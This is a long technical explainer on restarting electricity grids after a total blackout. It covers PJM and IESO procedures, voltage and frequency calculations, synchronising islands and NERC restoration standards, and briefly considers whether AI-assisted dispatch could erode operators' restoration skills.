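# Black start and manual grid restoration skills as AI enters power system control

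## What is a black start, and who does it?

A black start restarts an electricity grid, or part of one, after a total blackout, using generators that can start without power from the grid. System operators, the people at the control desks, start a few of these generators, send their power along selected lines to larger power stations that cannot start alone, and reconnect customers in small blocks as the supply grows. Few operators ever carry out a real black start. *The Black Box of Blackstart*, a paper from the US National Association of State Energy Officials (NASEO), describes complete grid failure as extremely rare. Spain and Portugal did have one in April 2025.

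### Why supply has to match demand

The wires of a grid store almost no electricity, so generators must produce what customers use at the moment they use it. In a conventional power station, a turbine turns a heavy rotor, and the rotors of all such stations on one connected grid spin in step. If customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the extra energy comes from the rotors' motion and they all slow down together, while if customers draw less, the rotors speed up. Engineers track this speed as frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. It should be 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe.

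Frequency is therefore a running measure of the balance between generation and load (what customers draw). FERC (2020), the US federal energy regulator, attributes departures from the scheduled frequency to imbalances between the two. *Balancing and Frequency Control (Part 1)*, a primer from NERC, the body that writes North America's reliability standards, compares the grid to a town's waterworks, where the pumps are the generators and the level in the storage tank is the frequency. When the town uses more water than the pumps deliver, the level drops. NERC (2019) told FERC in a petition that operators control frequency primarily by adjusting the output of generators.

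Small frequency deviations happen all day, but large ones can lead to even larger ones. PJM (2026), which coordinates the high-voltage grid across a large part of the eastern United States, gives the settings for its mid-Atlantic zone in its *System Restoration* manual. Automatic relays cut off 10% of load when frequency falls to 59.3 Hz, another 10% at 58.9 Hz and another 10% at 58.5 Hz. If frequency keeps falling and stays at or below 57.5 Hz for five seconds, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and each disconnection worsens the shortage for the generators still running.

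Changes in load or generation move the frequency much more on a small grid than on a continental one, where losing a power station barely affects it. PJM's rule of thumb for small systems is that shedding about 6% of load raises frequency by 1 Hz. During a restoration, PJM aims to keep frequency between 59.75 and 61.0 Hz. By the rule of thumb, a change of 7 or 8 megawatts (MW) in a 100 MW system is enough to cross that whole range, so an operator who reconnects one neighbourhood too many can undo an hour's work.

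Operators also have to watch voltage, the electrical pressure that pushes current through the wires. Unlike frequency, which is practically the same across a connected grid, voltage varies from place to place. Heavy load tends to lower it, while long, lightly loaded lines tend to raise it. This complicates a restart, because the grid then consists largely of such lines. PJM aims to keep voltage between 90% and 105% of its nominal value during restoration.

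### Why most power stations need outside power to start

A large thermal power station needs electricity to start. It has to run pumps and fans, move fuel, power its controls and feed current to the generator's field coils, which create the magnetic field needed to generate electricity. It normally takes this power from the grid, but it can't do so after a blackout. Stations have batteries and emergency generators, but PJM warns that these may power only the most essential safety systems and that nobody should count on them to start a unit.

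OpenEI's *Blackstart Capability Plan*, an entry in an online energy reference, explains that it would be uneconomical to give every station a standby supply large enough to start it, so starting power has to come over the lines from elsewhere. Hydroelectric stations are a common source because they need only enough electricity to open the intake gates and energise the field coils, and can then deliver a large block of power quickly. Certain combustion turbines can also do this, some of them with a small diesel generator to start them.

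Nuclear stations are of little help in the first day. PJM requires at least two independent outside power supplies, adequate voltage and a stable frequency before a unit can restart, and even after a controlled shutdown a unit normally takes 24 to 48 hours to return. Meanwhile, the station urgently needs outside power to keep its reactor safely shut down, and PJM aims to deliver that power within four hours.

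NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) defines a blackstart resource as a generator, with its equipment, that can start without support from the system or stay running when cut off from it. The generator must also be able to energise dead equipment, be included in the restoration plan, and meet the plan's needs for frequency and voltage control. A hospital's diesel generator can start unaided, but it is not a blackstart resource because it supplies only the hospital.

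Operators use the blackstart resource to energise a cranking path, which is the set of lines and transformers that carries starting power to another power station. This creates an island, an energised part of the grid that runs separately from the rest and has to balance its own generation and load. A restart usually creates several islands, which operators eventually have to join.

Joining two live islands is called synchronising. Each island has its own frequency and voltage, and one may be slightly ahead of the other in its cycle, a gap measured as a phase angle. The islands must nearly match in all three respects before anyone closes the breaker (the heavy switch) between them. A dial called a synchroscope shows how far apart the two cycles are and how quickly one is gaining on the other. PJM forbids any attempt without a synchroscope or a relay that checks the match, because a bad connection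 is likely to damage equipment and may black out one or both islands again. Operators need to synchronise only when both sides have running generators. If one side is dead, they can energise it from the other.

### How a blackout differs from an ordinary outage

Most power cuts don't require a black start. If a tree brings down a line and some streets lose power, for example, a crew isolates the damage, repairs it and closes a switch to reconnect them. The rest of the grid is still running at a steady frequency, and reconnecting a few thousand homes doesn't noticeably affect it.

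After a total blackout, operators have no live grid within the affected area to draw power from. The EIS Council, which campaigns for protection against catastrophic outages, describes black start as restarting the grid "from inside the blacked-out area". A neighbouring grid may still be able to supply power, and parts of Spain were restored in 2025 through the interconnection with France. Planners are nonetheless reluctant to rely on this. PJM concluded from the 2003 blackout in North America that its plan should not depend on neighbours. NERC and its regional partners surveyed US companies and found that restoration plans generally left out imported power, although several companies said they might use it if it was available.

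### Who acts

NERC uses "system operator" to mean a person at a control centre who operates the high-voltage grid, or directs its operation, in real time, though European companies often use the term for themselves. Some system operators work for a transmission operator, the company responsible for the reliability of its local transmission system. Others work for a reliability coordinator, which oversees several transmission operators and has the highest authority over reliable operation. NERC's rules require each transmission operator to write a restoration plan and its reliability coordinator to approve it. PJM is one of 11 reliability coordinators in the US parts of the Eastern and Western Interconnections, the two grids that cover most of the country outside Texas.

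Local companies mostly run the early stages of a restart, even though the reliability coordinator has the widest view of the grid. PJM states that just after a severe disturbance it cannot effectively coordinate the separate blacked-out areas. The local companies, which PJM calls transmission owners, restart their own systems using plans PJM has already approved. They decide which units to start and which customers to reconnect. PJM collects and passes on information, directs the restoration of lines at 500 kilovolts and above, approves the joining of islands that belong to different companies, and works out alternative steps if the plan cannot go ahead. It resumes central control only once enough of the system is running. Staff in many control rooms therefore need to know how to restart a grid, including those who normally work under a larger organisation's direction.

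Power station staff shut their units down safely, prepare them to restart, and tell the control room what state the units are in and how soon they could return. Once a unit is running, staff also help keep the frequency steady. A governor, the device that opens or closes a turbine's valves as its speed changes, does this automatically, and PJM tells plant operators not to block it during a restoration. PJM also tells them to act without waiting for instructions if frequency falls below 59.5 Hz or rises above 61.0 Hz.

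Substation crews check what operators cannot see from the control room. They confirm whether breakers are open or closed, read meters, reset alarms and look for damage along the cranking path.

Distribution companies run the lower-voltage lines to homes and businesses, so they control most of the load an island needs to stay stable. *Zero power on the grid. Now what?* (Ortiz Noval) gives the Spanish distributor e-distribución's own account of the April 2025 restart. It reports that the national grid company told e-distribución when to add load, at first in steps of 25 or 50 MW, and that the work took almost 90 control-centre technicians and about 750 people in the field.

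### What operators see, and how they talk

Operators see the grid through two layers of computing. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) gathers measurements and breaker positions from units in substations and sends switching commands back. The energy management system (EMS) uses those measurements to analyse the grid. It can show which lines are overloaded now and estimate which would overload if another line or generator failed.

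A blackout makes control-room displays and the energy management system (EMS) less useful just when operators most want them. The collapse sets off a large number of alarms at once. A screen may show that a switch is open without showing whether the equipment behind it is fit for service, so PJM has operators rely on checks by people on site. PJM also considers the EMS's what-if analysis "of little value until most of the transmission network is restored". The true overloads would often be worse than the computer indicates, so operators either ignore those displays or treat them as a rough guide, and make estimates by hand where necessary.

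Time is also limited because the substation units that feed SCADA run on batteries when the power is out, and these can run down during a slow restart. PJM requires at least eight hours of backup at substations on the main grid and 24 hours at control centres. The companies in NERC's survey reported substation batteries designed to last from 4 to 70 hours, with most at eight.

PJM ranks voice as the most critical form of communication in a restoration, ahead of SCADA and data links. Operators talk by phone and radio, with satellite phones in reserve. They follow a strict routine for instructions, in which one person gives the instruction, the other repeats it back, and the first confirms that the repetition is right. This is a sensible precaution when the listener is about to energise a line that a crew may be standing next to.

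### Routine dispatch and restoration

Dispatch is the everyday work of deciding which generators run and how much each produces. It goes on around the clock, and operators start from a working grid. They have demand forecasts and schedules, and software automatically adjusts many generators to keep supply and demand balanced. The operators mostly watch for trouble and step in early. Distribution control rooms also have routine work, which Ortiz Noval puts at 450 scheduled tasks a day on e-distribución's network. People in both jobs get constant practice and quick feedback on their mistakes.

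In normal dispatch, operators adjust generation to match whatever customers use. During a restart, they choose which customers to connect, partly to keep the generators stable. PJM even counts customers it can cut off within ten minutes as part of its reserve, a term that in normal operation refers to spare generating capacity. Under NERC's definition, a restoration plan must carry the system to the point where the need to control frequency or voltage no longer determines which load operators reconnect next. After that, the work begins to resemble normal operation again.

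A restoration plan cannot settle everything beforehand, because planners do not know which units will be damaged or which lines will be out for maintenance when a blackout occurs. PJM instructs its operators to use "professional judgment" to modify the plan where real conditions differ from those studied. This depends on operators having such judgment about a situation they have probably never been in. NERC calls blackstart operation "extremely rare" and expects it to take place under stressful and unpredictable conditions. PJM requires yearly training and restoration exercises, and for many operators a simulator or a drill is the closest they will come to a black start in their careers.

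AI is now entering routine grid operation. In AI-assisted dispatch, machine-learning or language-model software forecasts, recommends or prepares actions, and a person approves them. Nobody appears to have measured whether grid operators will still be able to restart the grid if AI takes over more of their routine work. The answer depends a good deal on where restoration skill comes from. Someone who has spent years running a live grid knows its weak points and the people they deal with by phone, and probably has some feel for how voltage and frequency respond. If a restart draws heavily on that experience, handing the daily work to software will weaken operators' ability to do one, and the loss may go unnoticed until the next blackout. If the skill comes almost entirely from simulators and drills, AI in the daily job should matter much less, and the main concern is the quality of the drills.

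## How is a dead grid restarted, step by step?

Operators restart dead grids in much the same order from one country to another, although researchers divide the work up differently. Zou, Nikzad and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage*, list four phases: dividing the grid, recovering generators, recovering load and synchronising. Virginillo, Derviškadić and Paolone (2026), in *OPF-Based Optimal Power System Network Restoration Considering Frequency Dynamics*, list three: black start, building a backbone of lines and generators, and reconnecting the remaining load. In the control room the work breaks down further. Planners can make some of the decisions at each step years ahead, and others have to wait for the day:

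| Step | What planners can settle beforehand | What operators must judge on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Establish what has failed | Whom to call and what to ask | Which readings to believe |
| Divide the grid | Section boundaries, breakers to open | Which breakers come first, and how many sections the staff can handle |
| Choose a source | Blackstart units, agreements with neighbours | Whether a neighbour or surviving island is steady enough |
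| Energise a cranking path | Route, switching order, voltage limits | Another route if equipment has failed |
| Start larger stations | Power each one needs, usual start times | Which station can really return soonest |
| Add load | Priority customers, largest safe block | How much a street will draw after hours without power |
| Join islands | Where the synchronising equipment is | Whether both islands are steady, and when to close |
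| Return to normal dispatch | Conditions for handing back control | Whether the data are good enough |

Like PJM, Ontario's grid operator, IESO, allows departures from the written procedure. The *Ontario Power System Restoration Plan* (2025) lets the manager on shift decide when to depart from it.

### Establishing what has failed

Before anyone starts a generator, operators check their communications. In PJM's *System Restoration* (2020), a set of training slides, they confirm that they can reach PJM, the neighbouring companies, the power stations and the substations, and they test the backup channels. Then they check their screens, where individual readings may be missing or wrong. PJM warns that the state estimator, a program that normally works out the condition of the whole grid from scattered measurements, will not work in a complete or even a partial blackout. The what-if analysis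 in the EMS also stops because it depends on the state estimator.

Operators next survey the generators, beginning with any that are still running. They need to know where each one is, whether it is damaged, how steady its frequency is and how much more it could produce. IESO's *Guide to Restoration* (2025) works through a hypothetical blackout in which a small electrical island with wind, gas and hydroelectric generators survives. A nuclear unit has disconnected from the grid but still powers its own equipment. IESO's operators would steady the island first. If they could not control or monitor it, they might black it out deliberately to protect the equipment connected to it. No planner can make that decision in advance, because it means cutting power to people who still have it, perhaps based on bad readings.

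### Opening breakers to divide the grid

When a fault hits a single line, automatic breakers open and disconnect it. In a total blackout many breakers stay closed, and IESO assumes in its example that every breaker in the dead area does. Energising one line would then also energise whatever is connected beyond it, including far more customers than the first generator could supply. Transmission companies therefore have to open the breakers in the dead area before power returns.

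They cannot do it all at once, so IESO expects them to begin near the blackstart stations and other likely sources, without waiting for instructions. In its example, the transmission company already knows which hydroelectric station will start first and that the nuclear station has priority for the power. It begins clearing the path between them before discussing strategy with IESO. Written plans are especially useful here because they let work proceed while the control rooms are still trying to reach each other.

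Crews have limited time because the breakers themselves need power. Under a common standard that PJM cites, an eight-hour substation battery has to allow for one full operation of each device, so there may be little power left to correct mistakes. Crews may also have less than eight hours to act, because some breakers can fail before the battery runs out. Those that use the insulating gas SF6 can stop working after one to six hours without mains power, as the gas cools and loses pressure. Breakers driven by compressed air can't close once the pressure has dropped too far.

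Planners can draw the section boundaries beforehand. In the scheme Zou and colleagues describe, each section contains one blackstart unit and operators restore all the sections in parallel. More sections can save time, but each is weaker and needs someone to run it. IESO decides on the day how many paths to restore at once, because it may not have enough operators on shift to restore as many as it would like.

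### Starting from a live neighbour or from islands

Operators now need a source of power. They can restore from a live grid, which engineers often call "top-down", or build up from islands, which they often call "bottom-up". PJM may use either approach or both together, and announces its choice on a conference call once it knows the state of the system.

A neighbouring grid that still has power is a much easier source to restart from, because a large grid holds frequency and voltage steadier. PJM tells companies to look for any chance to connect to the Eastern Interconnection as soon as possible. Companies that connect no longer have to calculate the emergency reserve that an isolated island needs.

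Relying on a neighbouring grid has drawbacks. The neighbour may be blacked out too, or its operator may refuse to help. Restoration also has to spread outward from the border, so distant power stations wait while their boilers cool and the substation batteries run down. Operators can instead grow islands in several places at once, close to the stations that need power soonest, but they then have to keep several fragile systems stable and join them.

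IESO wants to restart the grid from the strongest source available. In its example, the neighbouring grid is dark, the surviving island's frequency is unsteady and staff are still stabilising the nuclear unit, so the remaining option is the blackstart hydroelectric station. Even if IESO had chosen another source, it would have let the station finish starting in case that source failed. This seems wise, since starting the station unnecessarily is a much smaller problem than discovering an hour later that it is needed and nobody has prepared it.

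### Energising a cranking path without raising the voltage too far

Once the blackstart unit is running, the operator has to send its power down a line, called the cranking path, to a larger station. *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3*, the North American rule on restoration plans, requires planners to identify this path and its initial switching in advance and to set acceptable limits for voltage and frequency. The main danger at this point is too much voltage.

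A long power line behaves like a capacitor, a device that stores charge, and draws a charging current even when nobody at the far end is using power. This produces reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work and is measured in megavars (MVAr). A surplus of reactive power raises voltage. Customers' motors normally absorb much of the surplus, but a cranking path has almost no customers at first.

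A short calculation gives the size of the problem. Let E be the generator's internal voltage, and let X be its source reactance, the opposition that its windings and transformer offer to alternating current. Let B be the line's charging susceptance, the charging current it draws per unit of voltage. All three are in "per unit", meaning fractions of the generator's rated values, so a voltage of 1.0 is normal. The charging current is B times the line voltage V. Because this current runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of the voltage, passing it through X raises the voltage by XBV instead of lowering it. So V = E + XBV, which rearranges to:

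V = E / (1 − XB)

With E = 1.0, X = 0.42 and B = 0.3, V = E/(1 − XB) = 1/0.874 = 1.144. The voltage is therefore about 14% too high before the generator's voltage regulator acts, while PJM allows 5% during a restoration.

For a generator rated at 200 megavolt-amperes (MVA), B = 0.3 corresponds to 60 MVAr. By PJM's typical figures, about 35 miles of 500 kilovolt (kV) line or 200 miles of 230 kV line would produce that much reactive power. Underground cable produces far more per mile, so 4 to 12 miles at 230 kV would be enough.

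The rise grows faster than the length of the line, and doubling the length would make the voltage 34% too high. Adding a second identical generator in parallel would halve X and cut the original rise to about 7%, so starting another unit before extending the path can help. The formula treats the line as a single lump, but on a real line the voltage climbs further towards the open end, so the highest voltage on the line exceeds the reading at the generator.

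PJM has operators switch off capacitor banks, which add reactive power, until about 40% of the system's load has returned. They switch on shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, and run generators at a lower voltage than usual. Before energising a 500 kV line, they lower the voltage at the sending end to 475 kV or less. In the worked example, lowering E by 5% would still leave the line's voltage nearly 9% too high, so reactors or customer load would have to lower it further.

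PJM turns this into simple rules for its largest lines. Each mile of 500 kV line needs at least 30 MW of connected generating capacity and 20 MW of load. A mile of line produces about 1.7 MVAr, while that much generation can absorb about 2 MVAr and that much load about 1.8, so the rules carry a safety factor of roughly two. In an exercise from PJM's *System Restoration* (2025), a student guide with the same title as the slides, operators have energised 20 miles and want to add 40 more. They have 2,500 MW of capacity and 1,500 MW of load, more than the 1,800 MW and 1,200 MW that 60 miles need. But the voltage is already about 510 kV, and under PJM's guidelines the operator has to lower it before adding the line.

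These rules apply when operators have no detailed study of the path. With a study, PJM accepts as little as 3 MW of load per mile, provided enough equipment nearby can absorb the reactive power. PJM also accepts that operators may sometimes need to energise a large line without meeting every guideline. An operator who has to leave the planned route therefore has no study to follow, and must either wait for more load or take a risk that nobody has calculated.

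### Transformers and protective relays

Energising a transformer on the path can also disturb the island. The transformer's iron core may still hold some magnetism from when the grid failed. If the operator energises it at the wrong point in the voltage cycle, the new magnetism adds to the old and the core saturates. The transformer then draws an inrush current, often several times its normal current, which can pull down the voltage of a small island. PJM recommends switches that connect at the peak of the voltage wave, when the disturbance is smallest. It also has operators energise large lines and transformers separately, so that the disturbances don't coincide.

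Relays, the devices that detect faults and open breakers, can also cause problems during a restart because engineers set them for a strong grid. A relay may respond to inrush as if it were a fault and disconnect a healthy transformer. It may also miss a real fault, because a few generators cannot push as much current into a short circuit as a whole grid can. Partly for this reason, PJM wants 600 MW of generation nearby before operators energise a 500 kV line, with both the main and backup relays in service.

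Planners can check relay settings along the intended path, but not along every path an operator might improvise after a failure. Operators also have to decide what to do about equipment that disconnected automatically during the collapse. PJM notes that current surges can lock out serviceable transformers and reactors. Either a crew has to inspect the equipment, if they can reach it, or the operator has to route power around it.

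### Starting the larger stations

Once power reaches a larger station, its staff can run the pumps and fans. How soon the station generates electricity depends on its type and how hot it still is. PJM gives about ten minutes for small combustion turbines and up to an hour for large ones. A steam unit with a conventional drum boiler takes 1 to 20 hours. A supercritical unit, which heats water at a pressure too high for ordinary boiling, takes 4 to 20 hours.

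PJM prioritizes hot units that can return within four hours, then units that can help control frequency. The planners' list of start times is only a starting point. Software can compute a start-up order from those times, but it needs accurate reports from the stations, just as an operator does.

Nuclear stations are among the first sites to receive power, although they are among the last to resume generating. PJM gives this priority even to reactors that were already shut down before the blackout. IESO puts all nuclear sites first on its list, partly because it hopes to recover surviving reactors in time to help with the restoration. This can be hard for the operator of a small electrical island to follow, because the same few megawatts might start a gas turbine within the hour. But people should make this decision calmly beforehand and put it in a written plan, so that the operator doesn't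 have to weigh reactor safety against speed during a blackout.

A large steam unit takes power while it warms up, but once connected it has to produce at least a minimum output to run steadily. The operator therefore needs customers ready to use that power.

### Adding load in blocks

Early in a restart, IESO reconnects load only to power equipment that the restoration needs, to hold down voltage, or to give generators enough load to supply. A hospital away from the cranking path may have to run on its own generators while it waits. IESO allows operators to reconnect such priority customers if this does not significantly delay the rest of the restoration. How much delay is acceptable depends on how long the customer has been without power and how well its backup is holding out.

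Every new block of load takes energy from the spinning rotors until the turbines respond. Engineers describe a rotor's stored energy with the inertia constant H, which is the energy divided by the generator's rating. A 200 MVA unit with H = 4 seconds stores 800 megajoules, enough to supply its full rating for four seconds. If the load suddenly grows by ΔP, frequency starts to fall at:

df/dt = −ΔP·f0 / (2HS)

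Here f0 is the normal frequency and S is the generator's rating. The 2 appears because a rotor's energy depends on the square of its speed. If this unit runs alone at 50 Hz and the operator connects 10 MW of load, the frequency starts to fall at 10 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 200), or about 0.31 Hz per second.

The governor then opens the turbine's valves. Most governors have a built-in slope called droop. With 5% droop, the frequency settles 5% lower, or 2.5 Hz on this grid, when output rises from zero to the full rating. Ten megawatts is one-twentieth of the rating, so the frequency settles 0.125 Hz lower. The operator raises the governor's set point to bring it back to 50 Hz, and only then connects the next block.

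Frequency falls further than the settled drop before it recovers, because valves and turbines take time to respond. If they did nothing for one second, it would fall by 0.31 Hz, two and a half times the settled drop. Zou and colleagues treat the lowest point, called the nadir, as the critical measure of safety because it can trigger the relays that automatically disconnect customers.

These figures imply much smaller frequency changes than PJM's rule of thumb that shedding 6% of load in a small island raises frequency by 1 Hz. This is probably because PJM uses its rule mainly for islands short of generation, where the turbines have little spare output. The droop calculation assumes that the turbine has spare output and the governor is free to move. An operator has to know which of these conditions the island is in.

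#### When the load is twice what the operator expected

A street that used 10 MW before a long blackout may draw much more when its power returns, an effect called cold load pickup. Refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners normally switch on and off at different times, so only some of them are running at any moment. After several hours without power, they all switch on together.

*Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the extra demand when power returns into two stages. Motors and local transformers cause a surge that lasts a few seconds. Heating and cooling equipment then keeps demand high for minutes or hours, and demand in this stage can start at several times its normal level.

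If the street draws 20 MW instead of 10, the initial fall in frequency doubles to about 0.63 Hz per second and the settled drop doubles to 0.25 Hz. The operator did nothing wrong by the old figures. As the refrigerators and heaters return to their usual pattern, demand falls again, and generators must reduce output to stop the frequency from rising.

Local solar panels make the load even harder to estimate. Before the blackout they supplied part of the street's demand, so the control room saw only the remainder. The panels usually reconnect after a delay, so the street draws its full demand from the grid at first, then less as they come back. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, warns in a technical brochure that uncontrolled local generation complicates both the first load pickup and later ones.

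#### How large a block should be

Operators commonly limit each block to 5% of the generating capacity that is running, which would be 10 MW for the 200 MVA unit. Zou and colleagues argue that this rule can allow too little load or too much, because it doesn't account for inertia or how quickly the generators respond. For example, if H were 2 seconds instead of 4, frequency would initially fall twice as fast by the formula, but the rule would still allow 10 MW.

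PJM partly allows for this by using different factors for different machines. A steam unit can pick up about 5% of its rating, a hydroelectric unit 15% and a combustion turbine 25%. Operators use the same factors to work out whether an island could survive losing a generator. In one of PJM's examples, an island has 300 MW of steam capacity, 400 MW of combustion turbines and 100 MW of hydroelectric capacity. The factors give 15, 100 and 15 MW, or 130 MW in all. Relays would automatically disconnect another 50 MW of customer load, so the island can withstand a sudden loss of about 180 MW of generation, and no single generator should be producing more than that.

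A block of load that meets the 5% rule can still be connected at the wrong time. An exercise in PJM's student guide has 1,500 MW of capacity running with 5% droop at 59.9 Hz. The rule allows a 75 MW block, which would lower the settled frequency by 0.15 Hz to 59.75 Hz, the bottom of PJM's restoration range. The frequency would dip below that before settling. With a cold load twice that size, it would settle at 59.6 Hz. The operator would do better to raise the frequency first, as PJM recommends before any load pickup, or to connect a smaller block.

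Companies also disagree about when to reconnect customers whose relays disconnect them at low frequency. PJM advises against doing so early on, because each new block of load might set off the relays. If the relays disconnect too much load, the frequency could shoot up and the generators overspeed. IESO reconnects these customers first in an island that survived the blackout, so that the island has some protection if it loses another generator. The two probably differ because a surviving island may already be strong enough to take ordinary blocks without setting off the relays, while one just built from a single unit probably is not. Somebody has to decide when a new island is strong enough for these customers to be reconnected.

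### Wind, solar and batteries

Most wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters without heavy spinning rotors. Most restoration plans make little use of these inverter-connected resources. Zou and colleagues find that current plans either leave out energy storage or don't explicitly consider it. PJM normally excludes wind, solar and batteries when it works out how much starting power other generators will need.

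Shi and colleagues distinguish grid-following inverters, the ordinary kind, from grid-forming ones. A grid-following inverter measures the voltage already on the line and feeds in current to match it, so it cannot start a dead grid. A grid-forming inverter creates its own voltage and frequency, which other equipment can follow. It can also change its output almost instantly when load arrives, without waiting for a valve to open as a turbine must.

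CIGRE describes practical tests and continuing use of grid-forming batteries that start themselves and then energise the wider grid and other generators, as a conventional blackstart unit would. A battery could also work alongside such a unit to reduce the impact of each load step.

A battery used to restart a grid can run out, and its inverter can usually supply only a little more than its rated current. This limit makes it harder to meet the inrush current that transformers draw when they are energised, and relays may have trouble recognising a fault. Planners need to model these effects. *Distribution feeder and critical load blackstart and restoration using inverter based resources* criticises an earlier scheme for leaving out both inrush and line charging.

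Wind and solar also complicate a restart because their output changes with the weather. IESO may tell a wind farm in a small island to shut down if its output varies too much. Virginillo and colleagues report that one European grid company plans to run at 51 Hz in the early stages to keep solar power off the grid. They consider it impractical to rely on variable sources early in a real restoration, since operators will give up some supply to reduce the risk of another collapse.

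That is a reasonable choice while enough conventional stations remain, but it will become harder to sustain as they close. ISON's *System Restoration and Black Start* (2025) records a meeting of grid companies from Australia, the United States, Ireland, Denmark and Great Britain, which are exploring new strategies for grids that run mainly on inverters. For now, an operator often has to judge when an island is strong enough to accept a wind farm and how much of the farm's output to count on.

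### Joining the islands

Joining islands lets them share reserves and pick up larger blocks of load. Planners identify in advance the substations that have a synchroscope or a suitable relay. During restoration, PJM requires operators to show that each island can hold its own frequency and voltage. Operators also choose a line that can carry the expected flow, and have others ready to strengthen the link or serve as backups.

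Operators normally adjust the smaller island's frequency to match the larger one's, because the smaller island's is easier to change. If the two frequencies differ by 0.1 Hz, the phase angle between the islands goes through a full circle every ten seconds, or 36 degrees each second. If a breaker takes a tenth of a second to close, the angle changes by almost 4 degrees between the operator's command and the moment it closes.

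If the islands differ in phase by an angle δ when the breaker closes, power suddenly flows between them. With both voltages at 1.0 per unit and a total reactance X between the islands, the flow in per unit is sin(δ)/X. If X is 0.5 on a 200 MVA base, closing at 10 degrees sends about 70 MW across the breaker, and closing at 30 degrees sends 200 MW, twenty times the load block in the earlier example.

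Typical limits for connecting a large generator are differences of about 10 degrees in phase angle, 5% in voltage and less than 0.1 Hz in frequency. Engineers may choose other limits for connecting two islands, depending on the islands' size and the line between them. Under PJM's synchronising instructions, the synchroscope's needle should be moving slowly in the "fast" direction, which means that the incoming side is gaining slightly on the other. Some substations use three lamps instead, and all of them should be dark. Even if a relay checks the match, the operator who closes the breaker must be able to see the phase angle.

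The equipment can confirm that the islands match at that moment, but not that they will remain stable together. If a large motor starts or a wind farm's output drops just after the breaker closes, the weaker island may cause the stronger one to collapse. An operator may therefore wait to connect them, although this leaves each island vulnerable to the loss of its largest generator.

### Returning to normal dispatch

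After connecting two islands, operators recalculate the reserves and close more lines between them. In PJM's procedure, the company with more generating capacity controls the frequency of the combined area. The other company adjusts its generation or load to keep the flow between them on schedule. If both corrected the frequency independently, they could work against each other.

PJM returns to automatic control in stages. At first its operators may have too little data for it, so they announce changes in generation over a conference line and each company supplies its share. They start with the estimate that changing generation by 1% of load moves the frequency by 0.1 Hz, then adjust based on the result. Once they have a reliable frequency reading, software can send corrections to the generators. When the lines to neighbouring grids are back, the software also controls the flow across them.

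Market pricing returns last. IESO suspends its electricity market in a widespread blackout, and PJM does not choose generators by cost until the system is more fully restored and its dispatch software is working. PJM's written conditions for resuming central control include accurate data and a working calculation of the balance between supply and demand. Its operators must still decide whether the readings are good enough to act on, while the local companies continue to watch their own lines.

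## What must operators know and rehearse?

In North America, transmission companies must have a restart plan, and the people who would carry it out must have some training. The main rule, NERC's EOP-005-3 (*System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*), has 16 requirements, mostly for transmission operators and the companies that run power stations (generator operators). Reliability coordinators have their own rule, NERC's EOP-006-3 (*System Restoration Coordination*), with eight requirements.

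These rules become binding in the United States once FERC approves them. FERC's *System Restoration Reliability Standards* (2011) approved the previous versions. NERC's board adopted the current versions in February 2017, and FERC approved them in January 2018. No replacement appears to be close. Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026) lists the standards that were out for comment or ballot in August 2026 and those due to take effect in the next few years, and it includes no new version of either rule.

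| Duty | Who has it | Minimum | Evidence the rules suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the plan | Transmission operator | Every year | Dated review sheet or receipts |
| Verify that the plan works | Transmission operator | Every five years | Documents such as power-flow results |
| Test each blackstart resource | Generator operator | Every three calendar years | Test records |
| Train system operators | Transmission operator | Every year, no set hours | Course material |
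| Train field crews with special restoration tasks | Transmission and distribution companies | Two hours every two calendar years | Course material, dates and durations |
| Train staff who start blackstart units | Generator operator | Two hours every two calendar years | Course material, dates and durations |
| Hold restoration drills | Reliability coordinator | Two every calendar year | Dated documents |
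| Invite each company in the plans to a drill | Reliability coordinator | Once every two calendar years | Proof of the request |
| Take part in drills | Transmission and generator operators | When the coordinator asks | Proof of participation |

### Writing the plan and getting it approved

A restoration plan must identify each blackstart resource by name, location, type and capacity in megawatts and megavars. It must explain how nuclear stations will get outside power and which loads operators need to reconnect to run substations and steady the generators. It also needs procedures for reconnecting with neighbouring companies and for handing control back to the balancing authority, the organisation that normally matches supply and demand in the area.

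The reliability coordinator has 30 days to approve a restoration plan or reject it with reasons. It checks that the plan fits its own strategy and the plans of the other transmission operators in its area. Coordinators also read each other's plans, and have 60 days to report a conflict and another 30 to resolve it. These reviews matter because two companies could each write a sensible plan that assumes the other will energise the line between them first.

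Plans go out of date as the grid changes. If an unplanned permanent change would affect a company's ability to carry out its plan, the company has 90 days to submit a revision. For a planned change, it must submit the revision before making the change. NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (2016), an early draft of the current rule, explains that the drafters didn't want to require a new approval each time somebody renumbered a piece of equipment. That is reasonable, but it leaves the company to decide which changes matter, and a wrong breaker number may well matter to an operator following the plan.

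Every system operator must have access to the latest approved plan, either electronically or on paper, in both the main and backup control rooms. A company that keeps only an electronic copy complies, even though its operators would need a working computer to read the instructions for a blackout.

### Verifying the plan

At least once every five years, a transmission operator must verify that its restoration plan would work by analysing real events, running simulations or carrying out tests. Companies presumably rely mostly on simulation, since they would not black out a city to test a plan.

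The rule calls for a combination of steady-state and dynamic simulations. A steady-state simulation calculates where voltages and power flows settle after a switching step. A dynamic simulation tracks voltage and frequency as they change, including how low the frequency dips before it settles. The final text requires the company to check that the blackstart resource can supply the cranking path and the first loads, and that the generators and loads in the plan can hold voltage and frequency within limits. The drafters of the 2016 version wanted the dynamic simulation to cover every step of the restoration, but the final text doesn't require that.

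Engineers can do all of this in an office without involving a system operator. The rule also doesn't require the company to simulate alternatives to the planned route.

### Testing the generators

Blackstart units need physical tests at least once every three calendar years. Because the rule counts calendar years, a unit tested in January 2025 may not need another test until December 2028.

In the test, the unit has to start, or stay running, without the grid and energise a bus, the heavy conductor that joins lines and transformers at a station. If energising a bus isn't possible, the tester can confirm the capability another way, such as by checking that the breaker's closing relay would work. The transmission operator sets the minimum length of the test. The unit doesn't have to energise the cranking path or start another station's pumps, so a company can comply for decades without trying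 the whole sequence on real equipment.

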